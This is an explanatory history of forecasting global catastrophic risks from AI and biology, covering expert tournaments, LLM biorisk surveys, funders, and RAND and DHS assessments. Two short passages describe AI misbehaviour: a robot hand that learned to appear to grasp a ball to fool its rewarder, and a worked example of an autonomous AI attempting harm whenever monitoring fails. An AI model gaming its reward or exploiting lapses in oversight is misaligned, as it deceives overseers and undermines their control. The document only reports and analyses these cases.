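With a = 2, an average of 70 per cent becomes 84 per cent. The same adjustment would reduce a catastrophic risk estimate of 1 per cent about a hundredfold, to 0.01 per cent. Good Judgment could choose a suitable value of a by testing different values against hundreds of questions with known answers, but there is no such record for global catastrophes.

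### Test questions and repeated rounds

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke had developed another way to reward accuracy. In his method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, they give a median estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90 per cent of the time. If an expert's estimates are well judged, about one of 20 true answers should fall below the range, nine between its lower end and the median, nine between the median and its upper end, and one above the range.

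Suppose the counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1 for one expert and 6, 4, 4 and 6 for another, whose ranges are much too narrow. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is about 0.83 for the first expert and about one in 700,000 for the second. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second one that rewards narrower ranges. The overconfident expert still gets almost no weight because the calibration score is so low.

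The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, usually gives each expert equal weight. Experts estimate separately, a facilitator shares the estimates and reasons anonymously, and the experts revise their estimates, often several times. In an early exercise on how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and later rounds brought them much closer together. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, but people may still move towards the majority without learning anything, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

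ACE could test forecasters on the same kind of question that the intelligence agencies wanted answered. An analyst who uses Cooke's method has to assume that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the real one, and a Delphi exercise doesn't have to include any test of its participants.

### Why the choice of average matters

Most averages give similar results when experts say 40, 50 and 60 per cent. They can differ greatly for rare events. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent:

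Arithmetic mean = (0.1% + 1% + 10%) ÷ 3 = 3.7%

Geometric mean = (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.01 = 1%

The highest estimate contributes 90 per cent of the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low estimates. If the first expert's estimate changes from 0.1 to 0.0001 per cent, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to 0.1 per cent. The median, which is the middle estimate, stays at 1 per cent.

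An official who thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right number should use the arithmetic mean, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10 per cent is serious by itself. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three experts are guessing at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. In 2006, Battelle combined two groups' judgments using a weighted geometric mean. Most of the recent estimates of AI risk from forecasters are medians, which don't show how worried the most worried forecasters are.

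### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, Tetlock and several colleagues applied the tournament format to global catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up its results on biological risk with the institute, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists took part. The institute recruited the superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's ACE team. This is a documented transfer of the method from intelligence research to AI risk, involving the same scientist and some of the same forecasters.

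*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The institute next merged each superforecaster group with a specialist group, and the combined groups debated again before giving final forecasts. There were 59 main questions, and participants could earn money for persuasive arguments.

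A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The first two rows below show the medians for all causes together, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The specialists are the AI experts in the AI rows and seven biological risk experts in the last row.

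| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from pathogens | 1.01% | 0.012% |

The two groups' estimates differed most on AI in percentage points, but the ratio between them was larger for pathogens. Williams noticed that the specialists gave much higher estimates of the total biological danger, even though the groups roughly agreed about several ways it could arise, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Either some people had not reconciled their total estimate with its parts, or the specialists were worried about routes that the questions left out. Using a fault tree would have required the forecasters to specify which explanation was correct.

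On AI, many superforecasters doubted that very advanced systems would arrive soon, or thought it would be extremely hard to kill people in remote places. Different expectations about progress explain only part of the gap between the superforecasters' and specialists' estimates. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AI able to replace human labour arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent and the specialists' from 2 to 6 per cent, so the specialists' figure was still six times the superforecasters'.

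Four months of discussion changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this result would be puzzling if people were weighing evidence methodically. It would be less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions whose answers would come too late for a wrong forecast to embarrass them. The people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk would be. In comments on the institute's announcement, some participants gave simpler explanations for the lack of change, saying that replies could take more than a week and that typed messages were a poor way to explore a complicated disagreement.

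The sample was also unusual. About 42 per cent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That movement pays particular attention to existential risk, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations that study such risk. Only 7 of the 14 specialists in biological risk completed the final survey. We therefore can't use the medians to infer what biologists or AI researchers in general believe.

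The form of a question can greatly change the answer. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about 5 per cent when the question asked for a percentage, but about one in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave different examples. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on people used to thinking about probability, but the tournament did not test this.

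### AI and human-caused epidemics

In its later work on biology, the institute studied how specific advances in AI would change the risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The median specialist gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people.

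That figure rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems. It was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and safeguards lowered that estimate to 0.4 per cent. The safeguards included measures to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the generalists gave similar results.

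The two main figures also put a limit on how likely someone can think the advance is. The overall risk cannot be smaller than the part of it that comes from worlds in which AI passes the test:

0.3% ≥ 1.5% × P(AI matches the virologists)

An expert who gave exactly these answers would have to put the chance of AI matching the virologists in time at 20 per cent or less. Most participants did not expect AI to match them until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

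When the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people after the o3 result, their median forecast of an epidemic was again 0.3 per cent, not close to the 1.5 per cent that the first group had said it would forecast after such a result. The new group might have been less worried from the start, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason to be careful with forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that".

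The second survey also tested the forecasters, because their predictions could be checked against a real experiment. The non-profit Active Site was measuring whether LLMs helped novices with laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

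| Group | With the internet only | With the internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasts of those who knew most about laboratory work were the furthest from the result, but with so few forecasters, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. After learning the result, 65 forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their estimates also converged, as in a Delphi exercise, but this time in response to some evidence.

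### How forecasts of AI progress fared

On exams and benchmarks, forecasters made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had known answers by 2025. There were 172 questions in all, counting separate dates and versions. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened.

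| Achievement by AI | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The two groups were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The superforecasters were further off about AI but closer on some green technologies. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, compared with the specialists' $3.50 and an actual cost of $7.50. A general expectation of slow change among the superforecasters would explain both results.

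Individually, neither superforecasters nor specialists were more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of existing trends. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. ACE's finding about the value of pooling therefore held in this new field.

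The institute now regularly surveys AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts were far less extreme than AI company leaders' warnings that superintelligence was imminent.

In a survey in April and May 2026, the panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

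### The 2026 update on timelines

In the same survey, the panel also gave forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 per cent of professionals on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

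The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this would happen, the expert's median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters, who had been much more sceptical of AI progress in 2022, also gave 80 per cent, but their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

The experts' date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. An expert who gave that an 80 per cent chance, and who thought that AGI would then be as likely as not by 2050, would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. The overall chance would reach 50 per cent some years later, probably in the late 2050s.

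The experts and superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society. In 2025 the institute had asked them to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Asking what a panel will agree on can produce a different answer from asking whether a scenario will happen. A person who is sure that the scenario will not happen, but expects 20 per cent of the panel to say it has, should answer 20 per cent to the first question and zero to the second. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after a reader pointed out a mix-up of this kind, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

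### The limits of a track record

IARPA's standard was to trust a forecasting method only after it had predicted real events. Nobody can apply that standard to human extinction, because if AI caused it, almost nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival until 2100 would only slightly favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent for AI over the specialists' 3 per cent. Someone who began by thinking each estimate equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters' estimate a 50.7 per cent chance of being right (0.9962 ÷ (0.9962 + 0.97)).

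The institute tried another way to reward good long-range forecasts. Participants in the 2022 tournament predicted one another's answers as well as the events, and earned more if they predicted those answers accurately. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This would be good evidence for the low estimates if people who predict others' opinions well also predict the distant future well, but nobody has shown that they do. The superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts together.

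The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions and their beliefs about any of the long-run risks. Giving the most accurate participants more weight, as ACE did, would therefore not have raised or lowered the long-run estimates much. Skill at short-run forecasts might still carry over to long-run ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that the skill carries over completely. ACE's forecasters could often start from the frequency of similar events, such as past elections or ceasefires, but AI more capable than any yet built has no such record. Forecasters who habitually predict no change also score very well until something unprecedented happens. If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would take about 300 years of observation to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. In most years, a forecaster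 who said zero would get a better Brier score than one who correctly said 1 per cent.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled people have limited ability to anticipate rare or unprecedented events, but they argue that the methods can still inform important debates. The 2022 tournament included questions that resolve in 2030 and 2050, so researchers can eventually check whether accuracy over two years predicts accuracy over eight or more. Williams suggested asking more short-run questions that bear on policy, such as how many DNA companies screen their customers, and asking how the risk would change under different policies.

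Jackson and colleagues add that nobody can validate a risk model without comparing it to real outcomes, but waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the model's purpose. They propose checking parts of a model against experiments instead. The laboratory trial shows how useful this can be. Forecasters had expected LLMs to more than double the novices' success rate, but the LLMs provided no measurable benefit. Such a trial can correct one number in an attack pathway, but it provides little evidence about how often people will attempt an attack.

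Some decisions may not need an accurate estimate of the total probability. The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

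## The funders and agencies that joined biosecurity to AI, 2014 to 2026

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had to divide its money between the same kinds of risk. It began in 2014 as a joint project of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had given more than $100 million to a new think tank on technology and security, and about $50 million each to a leading biosecurity centre and to RAND, where the Delphi method originated.

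### Grants for biosecurity and AI

The table shows Open Philanthropy's larger dated grants to four institutions. CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose first subject was AI and security. All the amounts except the last come from funders' pages, such as Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. The last comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026).

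| Date | Recipient | Millions of dollars | Programme | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2.7 | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2017 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 16 | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Georgetown Center for Global Health Science and Security | 3.5 | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | CSET | 55 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
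| 2019 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 20.2 | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2021 | CSET | 8 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| August 2021 | CSET | 38.9 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| 2023 | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 10 | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2023 | RAND | 5.5 | AI | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | RAND | 10.5 | AI | Good Ventures |
| April 2024 | RAND | 2.5 | AI | Good Ventures |
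| May 2025 | RAND | 2.5 | AI | Good Ventures |
| September 2025 | RAND | 10 | AI | Longterm Wiki |

RAND also received $5 million in 2024 and a later $6 million for its Technology and Security Policy Center, according to Open Philanthropy. These grants bring RAND's AI total to about $42 million, three times the $14 million Open Philanthropy gave it for biosecurity. CSET received about twice as much as the Johns Hopkins centre, although the biosecurity grants started more than two years earlier.

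Some of the biosecurity money went to people from homeland security. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of DHS, has co-chaired the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which received $5.2 million in July 2022, according to Longterm Wiki's *Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense — General Support (2022)* (2026), and another $4.6 million in January 2025.

Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. In 2025 the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave about $1 million to RAND's technology centre, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*.

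### How far the two programmes overlapped

Open Philanthropy put biosecurity and AI under one heading, "Global Catastrophic Risks", but different people ran the two programmes. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led the biosecurity work, investigated the 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins and recommended the biosecurity gift to RAND. Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking, investigated the first CSET grant and recommended both of the 2023 AI gifts to RAND. The division was not strict, since the AI programme also gave $2.3 million to Global Shield, which campaigns on global catastrophic risks in general, according to Open Philanthropy.

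An interest in very large disasters linked the programmes. Snyder-Beattie had co-written the 2017 paper on existential risk and cost-effective biosecurity. Part of the 2017 grant to Johns Hopkins paid for work on pathogens that could cause a global catastrophe.

But the published case for CSET was mainly about the quality of advice officials received. Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and worried that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A race for it could make accidents more likely, or tempt a country to strike first in a crisis for fear of losing its weapons. This argument came partly from *Technology Roulette*, a report by the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, who had also written about bioterrorism.

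That case did not involve fault trees, event trees or any other way of calculating risk. The grant is good evidence that one funder carried its priorities from one field to another, but it provides no evidence that the funder also carried over a method.

The new centre's staff are better evidence of a transfer. CSET's first director of data science, Dewey Murdick, had been chief analytics officer and deputy chief scientist at DHS and had managed programmes at IARPA. Its director of operations had consulted for DHS and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Its director of strategy, Helen Toner, came from Open Philanthropy.

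Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about the grant, writing that it might be too early to give useful advice about AI and that drawing officials' attention to it could lead to harmful early regulation. Its case for the grant depended heavily on CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and it wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny went to the White House in 2021. Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant that August, and CSET, with Murdick now its director, announced the new agreement.

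### Jason Matheny's career

Matheny connects the institutions in the table more clearly than anyone else. According to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), he was working on HIV prevention in India when he learned that scientists had made poliovirus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and he now thought someone might eventually be able to recreate it in a basement. He wrote to Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment and had warned about biotechnology. Marshall invited him to a meeting, which introduced him to national security.

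Before IARPA, Jason Matheny held posts at institutions including the Center for Biosecurity and Oxford University, where he was associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. The Center for Biosecurity later became the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which received the largest biosecurity grants in the table. Matheny also worked at the Applied Physics Laboratory, which later funded the first year of the MTAIR map of AI risk.

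At IARPA, Matheny first worked on detecting biological weapons. He then led the office that ran the ACE forecasting tournament and became the agency's director in 2015. After founding CSET in 2019, he led White House policy on technology and national security. He became president of RAND in July 2022, according to an official *Jason Matheny Biography*, and still held the post in January 2026, when RAND (2026) announced a new head of research.

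In a June 2023 interview, *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023), Matheny argued that AI, cyberattacks and biology are all hard to govern because they involve things that can copy and perhaps change themselves. He said that if he had a year for his own research, he would study how to put safeguards on AI and synthetic biology comparable to those on nuclear technology.

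He also considers defence far more expensive than attack. Soon after joining RAND, he estimated that synthesizing a new virus cost $100,000 and developing a vaccine more than $1 billion, a ratio of at least 10,000 to 1. This ratio overstates the attacker's advantage, because making a virus is only part of carrying out an attack. The comparison with AI fits software that spreads by itself better than it fits a chatbot that helps someone plan a crime, or officials who slowly hand over their decisions to machines.

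RAND now has a single centre that studies both AI and biotechnology, described in *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*. RAND's page on terrorism risk also lists its comments on federal guidance for preventing the misuse of AI models.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The codified text, published by GovInfo, makes the secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA responsible for an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The Act also requires a strategy to protect civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it.

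The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction (quoted in Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*). Carlsmith's scenario, in which nearly everyone permanently loses power to AI, would meet that definition only if humans also went extinct. It could still count as a global catastrophic risk under the Act.

DHS gave the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND runs for it under contract. In the autumn of 2024, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers six hazards over the next 30 years. They thanked Matheny, among others, for advice.

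Their method was very different from the one DHS had used for bioterrorism in 2006. They searched research databases, reviewed unclassified literature and answered the same questions about each hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, how good the evidence was, whether the risk would change in the next decade, and what people could do about it. They measured harm by deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to society and loss of human capabilities.

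| Hazard | What the researchers found about its likelihood |
|---|---|
| Supervolcano | One super-eruption about every 15,000 years |
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | One impact about every 10 million years |
| Rapid climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics will become more common, but there is little evidence on engineered ones or laboratory accidents |
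| AI | "Deeply uncertain" |

The geological record is good enough to calculate the risk from volcanoes. A yearly chance of 0.000067 comes to about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. AI has no such record, and the researchers also found little rigorous modelling of the risk from AI.

Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. The evidence for several hazards was so thin that they would have had little confidence in any estimate, including one from structured expert elicitation. They also thought that ranking the six hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed, because such different processes cause them.

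The second reason resembles Kaplan and Garrick's objection to reducing a risk to one number, but they would have rejected part of the first. Willis and colleagues wrote that the true probability of an event like nuclear war cannot be known. For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability has no hidden true value to discover, and an analyst with little evidence can still report a wide range. But the estimates for nuclear war suggest that officials might not find such a range useful.

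### What the assessment concluded about AI

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own, but it could contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone who wants to cause one or by failing inside a system that people depend on.

They explained several kinds of failure. In a specification failure, designers give a system a goal that only approximates what they want. In a 2017 experiment, a person watching through a camera rewarded a robot hand for grasping a ball, and the robot learned to hover its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. In a robustness failure, a system trained in one setting goes wrong in another. In *Gender Shades* (2018), for example, the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial analysis software had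 error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

The researchers then considered how these failures could lead to the other hazards. For example, a faulty warning system could falsely alert a leader to incoming enemy missiles, or a model could suggest a dangerous new molecule. They noted that an attacker would still need the equipment and skill to make the molecule, a limit that RAND had begun to examine with experiments on attack planning.

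Willis and colleagues thought the likelihood of a loss of human control over a century was unknowable, but they saw "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. They also saw too little evidence that AI would turn existing dangers into global catastrophes in that time. But they cited surveys in which AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5 per cent in both 2016 and 2022.

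An official could easily take these conclusions to mean that the probability was low, though the researchers had explained elsewhere that low confidence does not mean low probability. A lack of evidence for a disaster is reassuring only if evidence would probably have appeared beforehand. Astronomers can say this of large asteroids because they have looked for them, but nobody could say it of AI in 2024 because the systems people feared did not yet exist. By September 2026 RAND's centre on AI was publishing advice on American strategy for superintelligence, which it said a growing number of experts considered possible.

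The assessment also listed ways to recover from most of the hazards, but called recovery "not applicable" to AI because the possible paths to disaster were too uncertain. That conclusion doesn't follow from the researchers' own account. If AI is dangerous mainly because it could cause a nuclear war or a pandemic, then the food stockpiles and faster vaccine development they recommended for those disasters would also help with recovery from an AI disaster.

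### How to choose without a probability

Matheny had worked on precise forecasts at IARPA, but in the 2023 interview he described RAND's research on "decision-making under deep uncertainty" as the other side of that work. Analysts using this approach look for a policy that does reasonably well across many possible futures. Robert Lempert, a leading developer of the approach, co-wrote the 2024 assessment.

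Suppose a government has three options for a new technology: do nothing, pay for safety tests, or ban it. The total losses below are invented and include the cost of each policy.

| Policy | Loss if the technology is fairly safe | Loss if it is very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 |
| Safety tests | 5 | 30 |
| Ban | 40 | 20 |

If p is the probability that the technology is very dangerous, the expected losses are:

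Do nothing: 100p

Safety tests: 5 + 25p

Ban: 40 − 20p

Tests are the best choice whenever p is between about 7 and 78 per cent, so officials who disagreed greatly about the danger could still agree on the policy. Barrett had reasoned in a similar way about chlorine trucks.

Schneider and Hauser record Matheny's suggestions for AI, which included safety testing, better security at AI laboratories and caution about releasing a model's code, because a release can't be undone. The approach still requires putting numbers on the losses. If the tests in the example missed most dangers and left a loss of 90 in the bad case, they would not be better than both of the other policies at any value of p.

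### Threat, vulnerability and consequence for AI

While RAND was preparing its assessment, DHS was studying the narrower question of how AI could affect chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required. The department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished its report in April 2024 and concluded that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every level of skill, and that gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security could make deliberate attacks and dangerous accidents more likely.

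The report recommended closer work with AI developers and shared standards for evaluating models. It was qualitative, unlike the 2006 bioterrorism assessment, which used thousands of probabilities. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

*Converging Risks* (2026) returns to the old threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, without numbers, to analyze AI in biology, cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and the military. The Federation of American Scientists, founded in 1945 by scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb, prepared the report with the Future of Life Institute, which had also helped fund Barrett and Baum's fault tree.

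A shorter companion, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, calls the formula a common heuristic in national security. It describes the terms in words rather than as probabilities, defining threat, for example, as an attacker's intentions and abilities. In a cyberattack, AI could help an intruder find a flaw faster, while victims' reliance on connected systems could spread the damage. This is a documented case of borrowing the formula, but only as a checklist, which cannot show whether one danger is larger than another.

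The federation acknowledged that AI may affect all three terms at once. If AI made each term 50 per cent larger, the risk would more than triple, since 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 is about 3.4. Someone who studied only one term would miss most of the increase.

It also acknowledged that threat and vulnerability "may blur" if AI systems become autonomous. Weak oversight could turn a powerful system into the attacker. Suppose monitoring fails 10 per cent of the time, and the AI attempts something harmful in half of those cases and never otherwise. The chance of an attempt is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Every attempt succeeds because monitoring has already failed, so the chance of harm is also 0.05. An analyst who used the general 10 per cent failure rate as the vulnerability would count the same weakness twice and get 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, one-tenth of the correct answer.

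This is a special case of Cox's objection that the terms are correlated. An analyst must first notice that the defence helps create the attacker, and can then avoid the mistake by using the probability of success given an attempt, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt defined it.

### The dispute over the funders' influence

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico described a network of AI advisers in Washington funded by Open Philanthropy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy funded, was paying fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Bordelon that the network was directing attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination. They also worried that rules aimed at catastrophes would favour the largest AI companies.

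That December, Bordelon reported that RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order after receiving more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The figure is consistent with the two AI gifts of 2023, which total $16 million. The order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, a policy in line with Open Philanthropy's concerns.

RAND confirmed that its staff had contributed. In October Matheny had told employees that the National Security Council, the Pentagon and DHS were worried about catastrophic risks from AI and had asked RAND for analyses.

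The grants and the confirmation show that people Open Philanthropy supported had access to officials, but not that RAND would have given different advice without the money. Matheny had published his article on human extinction in 2007, seven years before Open Philanthropy began, so the funder may have chosen him for opinions he already held. Open Philanthropy still had influence, because its money gave him a larger staff and brought his opinions more readers in government.

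RAND's 2024 assessment, which DHS paid for, found no compelling evidence that humans could lose control of AI within 30 years. That would be a surprising finding if the donors had set RAND's position on AI, which is the strongest version of the charge. The assessment can't show whether the donors influenced the work they did pay for, or RAND's choice of which questions to study.

Academic critics have examined the field's culture as well as its funding. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and several colleagues argue that online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions hold together a community with common moral beliefs, many of them from effective altruism. They argue that members then take those beliefs into companies, universities and policy organisations. The 2022 forecasting tournament offers some support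 for this, since many of its specialists had ties to effective altruism. But shared beliefs can come from shared evidence as well as social pressure, and a description of the community cannot establish whether its estimates of risk are too high.

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had made a related argument from inside the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021), objecting that research on existential risk relied on moral views few people hold, including that the number of future lives should dominate today's decisions. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had tried to stop the paper's publication, largely because they feared losing money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. This fear could distort research even if no funder had ever punished a critic, because researchers who expect to lose a grant may not write the criticism.

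## Biosecurity specialists test AI models, 2023 to 2026

Open Philanthropy and its grantees connected biosecurity and AI safety mainly through money and people. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that studied biological risks for the US government, also brought a method. In 2016 it estimated how much a controversial kind of virus research added to existing risks. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic asked it to examine whether chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon.

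### Gryphon's study of gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014 the White House paused federal funding for some of this work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, the National Institutes of Health then hired Gryphon to inform the board that would recommend a new policy. Gryphon studied laboratory accidents, deliberate acts against laboratories, the misuse of published information, and the benefits of the research.

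Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results to the board. Rocco Casagrande and his team had spent eight months estimating the change in risk when scientists worked with modified viruses instead of the natural strains that laboratories already held. For accidents, they multiplied three terms:

Risk = P(infection outside containment) × P(outbreak escapes local control) × consequences

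The team used fault trees to estimate the first term. They interviewed laboratory staff where the scientific literature had gaps. A computer drew many sets of values from the resulting ranges, as Battelle's had done for bioterrorism. The team then used epidemic models to estimate how far a disease would spread.

Suppose a natural strain has a 0.001 chance of infecting someone outside containment and a 0.1 chance of then escaping local control, and that a global outbreak would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. A modified strain that is twice as likely to escape local control raises it to 200. If the analysts had set the 0.001 ten times too high for both strains, both totals would be ten times too high, but the modification would still double the risk. However, officials cannot tell from a doubling whether the original risk was acceptable, a drawback that DHS's relative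 scale also had in 2006.

Gryphon calculated how often deliberate acts would have to happen to pose as much risk as accidents. Laboratories monitor their workers' health, so an accidental infection seldom starts an outbreak, while a secret infection of a member of the public is much more likely to. If accidents infect one worker a year, with a 0.5 per cent chance of an outbreak each time, and a secret infection has a 50 per cent chance of starting one, then one secret infection in a century poses an equal risk. Gryphon's own estimate was one every 50 to 200 years. It concluded from past incidents that security deserved as much attention as safety. Barrett had used the same kind of break-even calculation for chlorine trucks.

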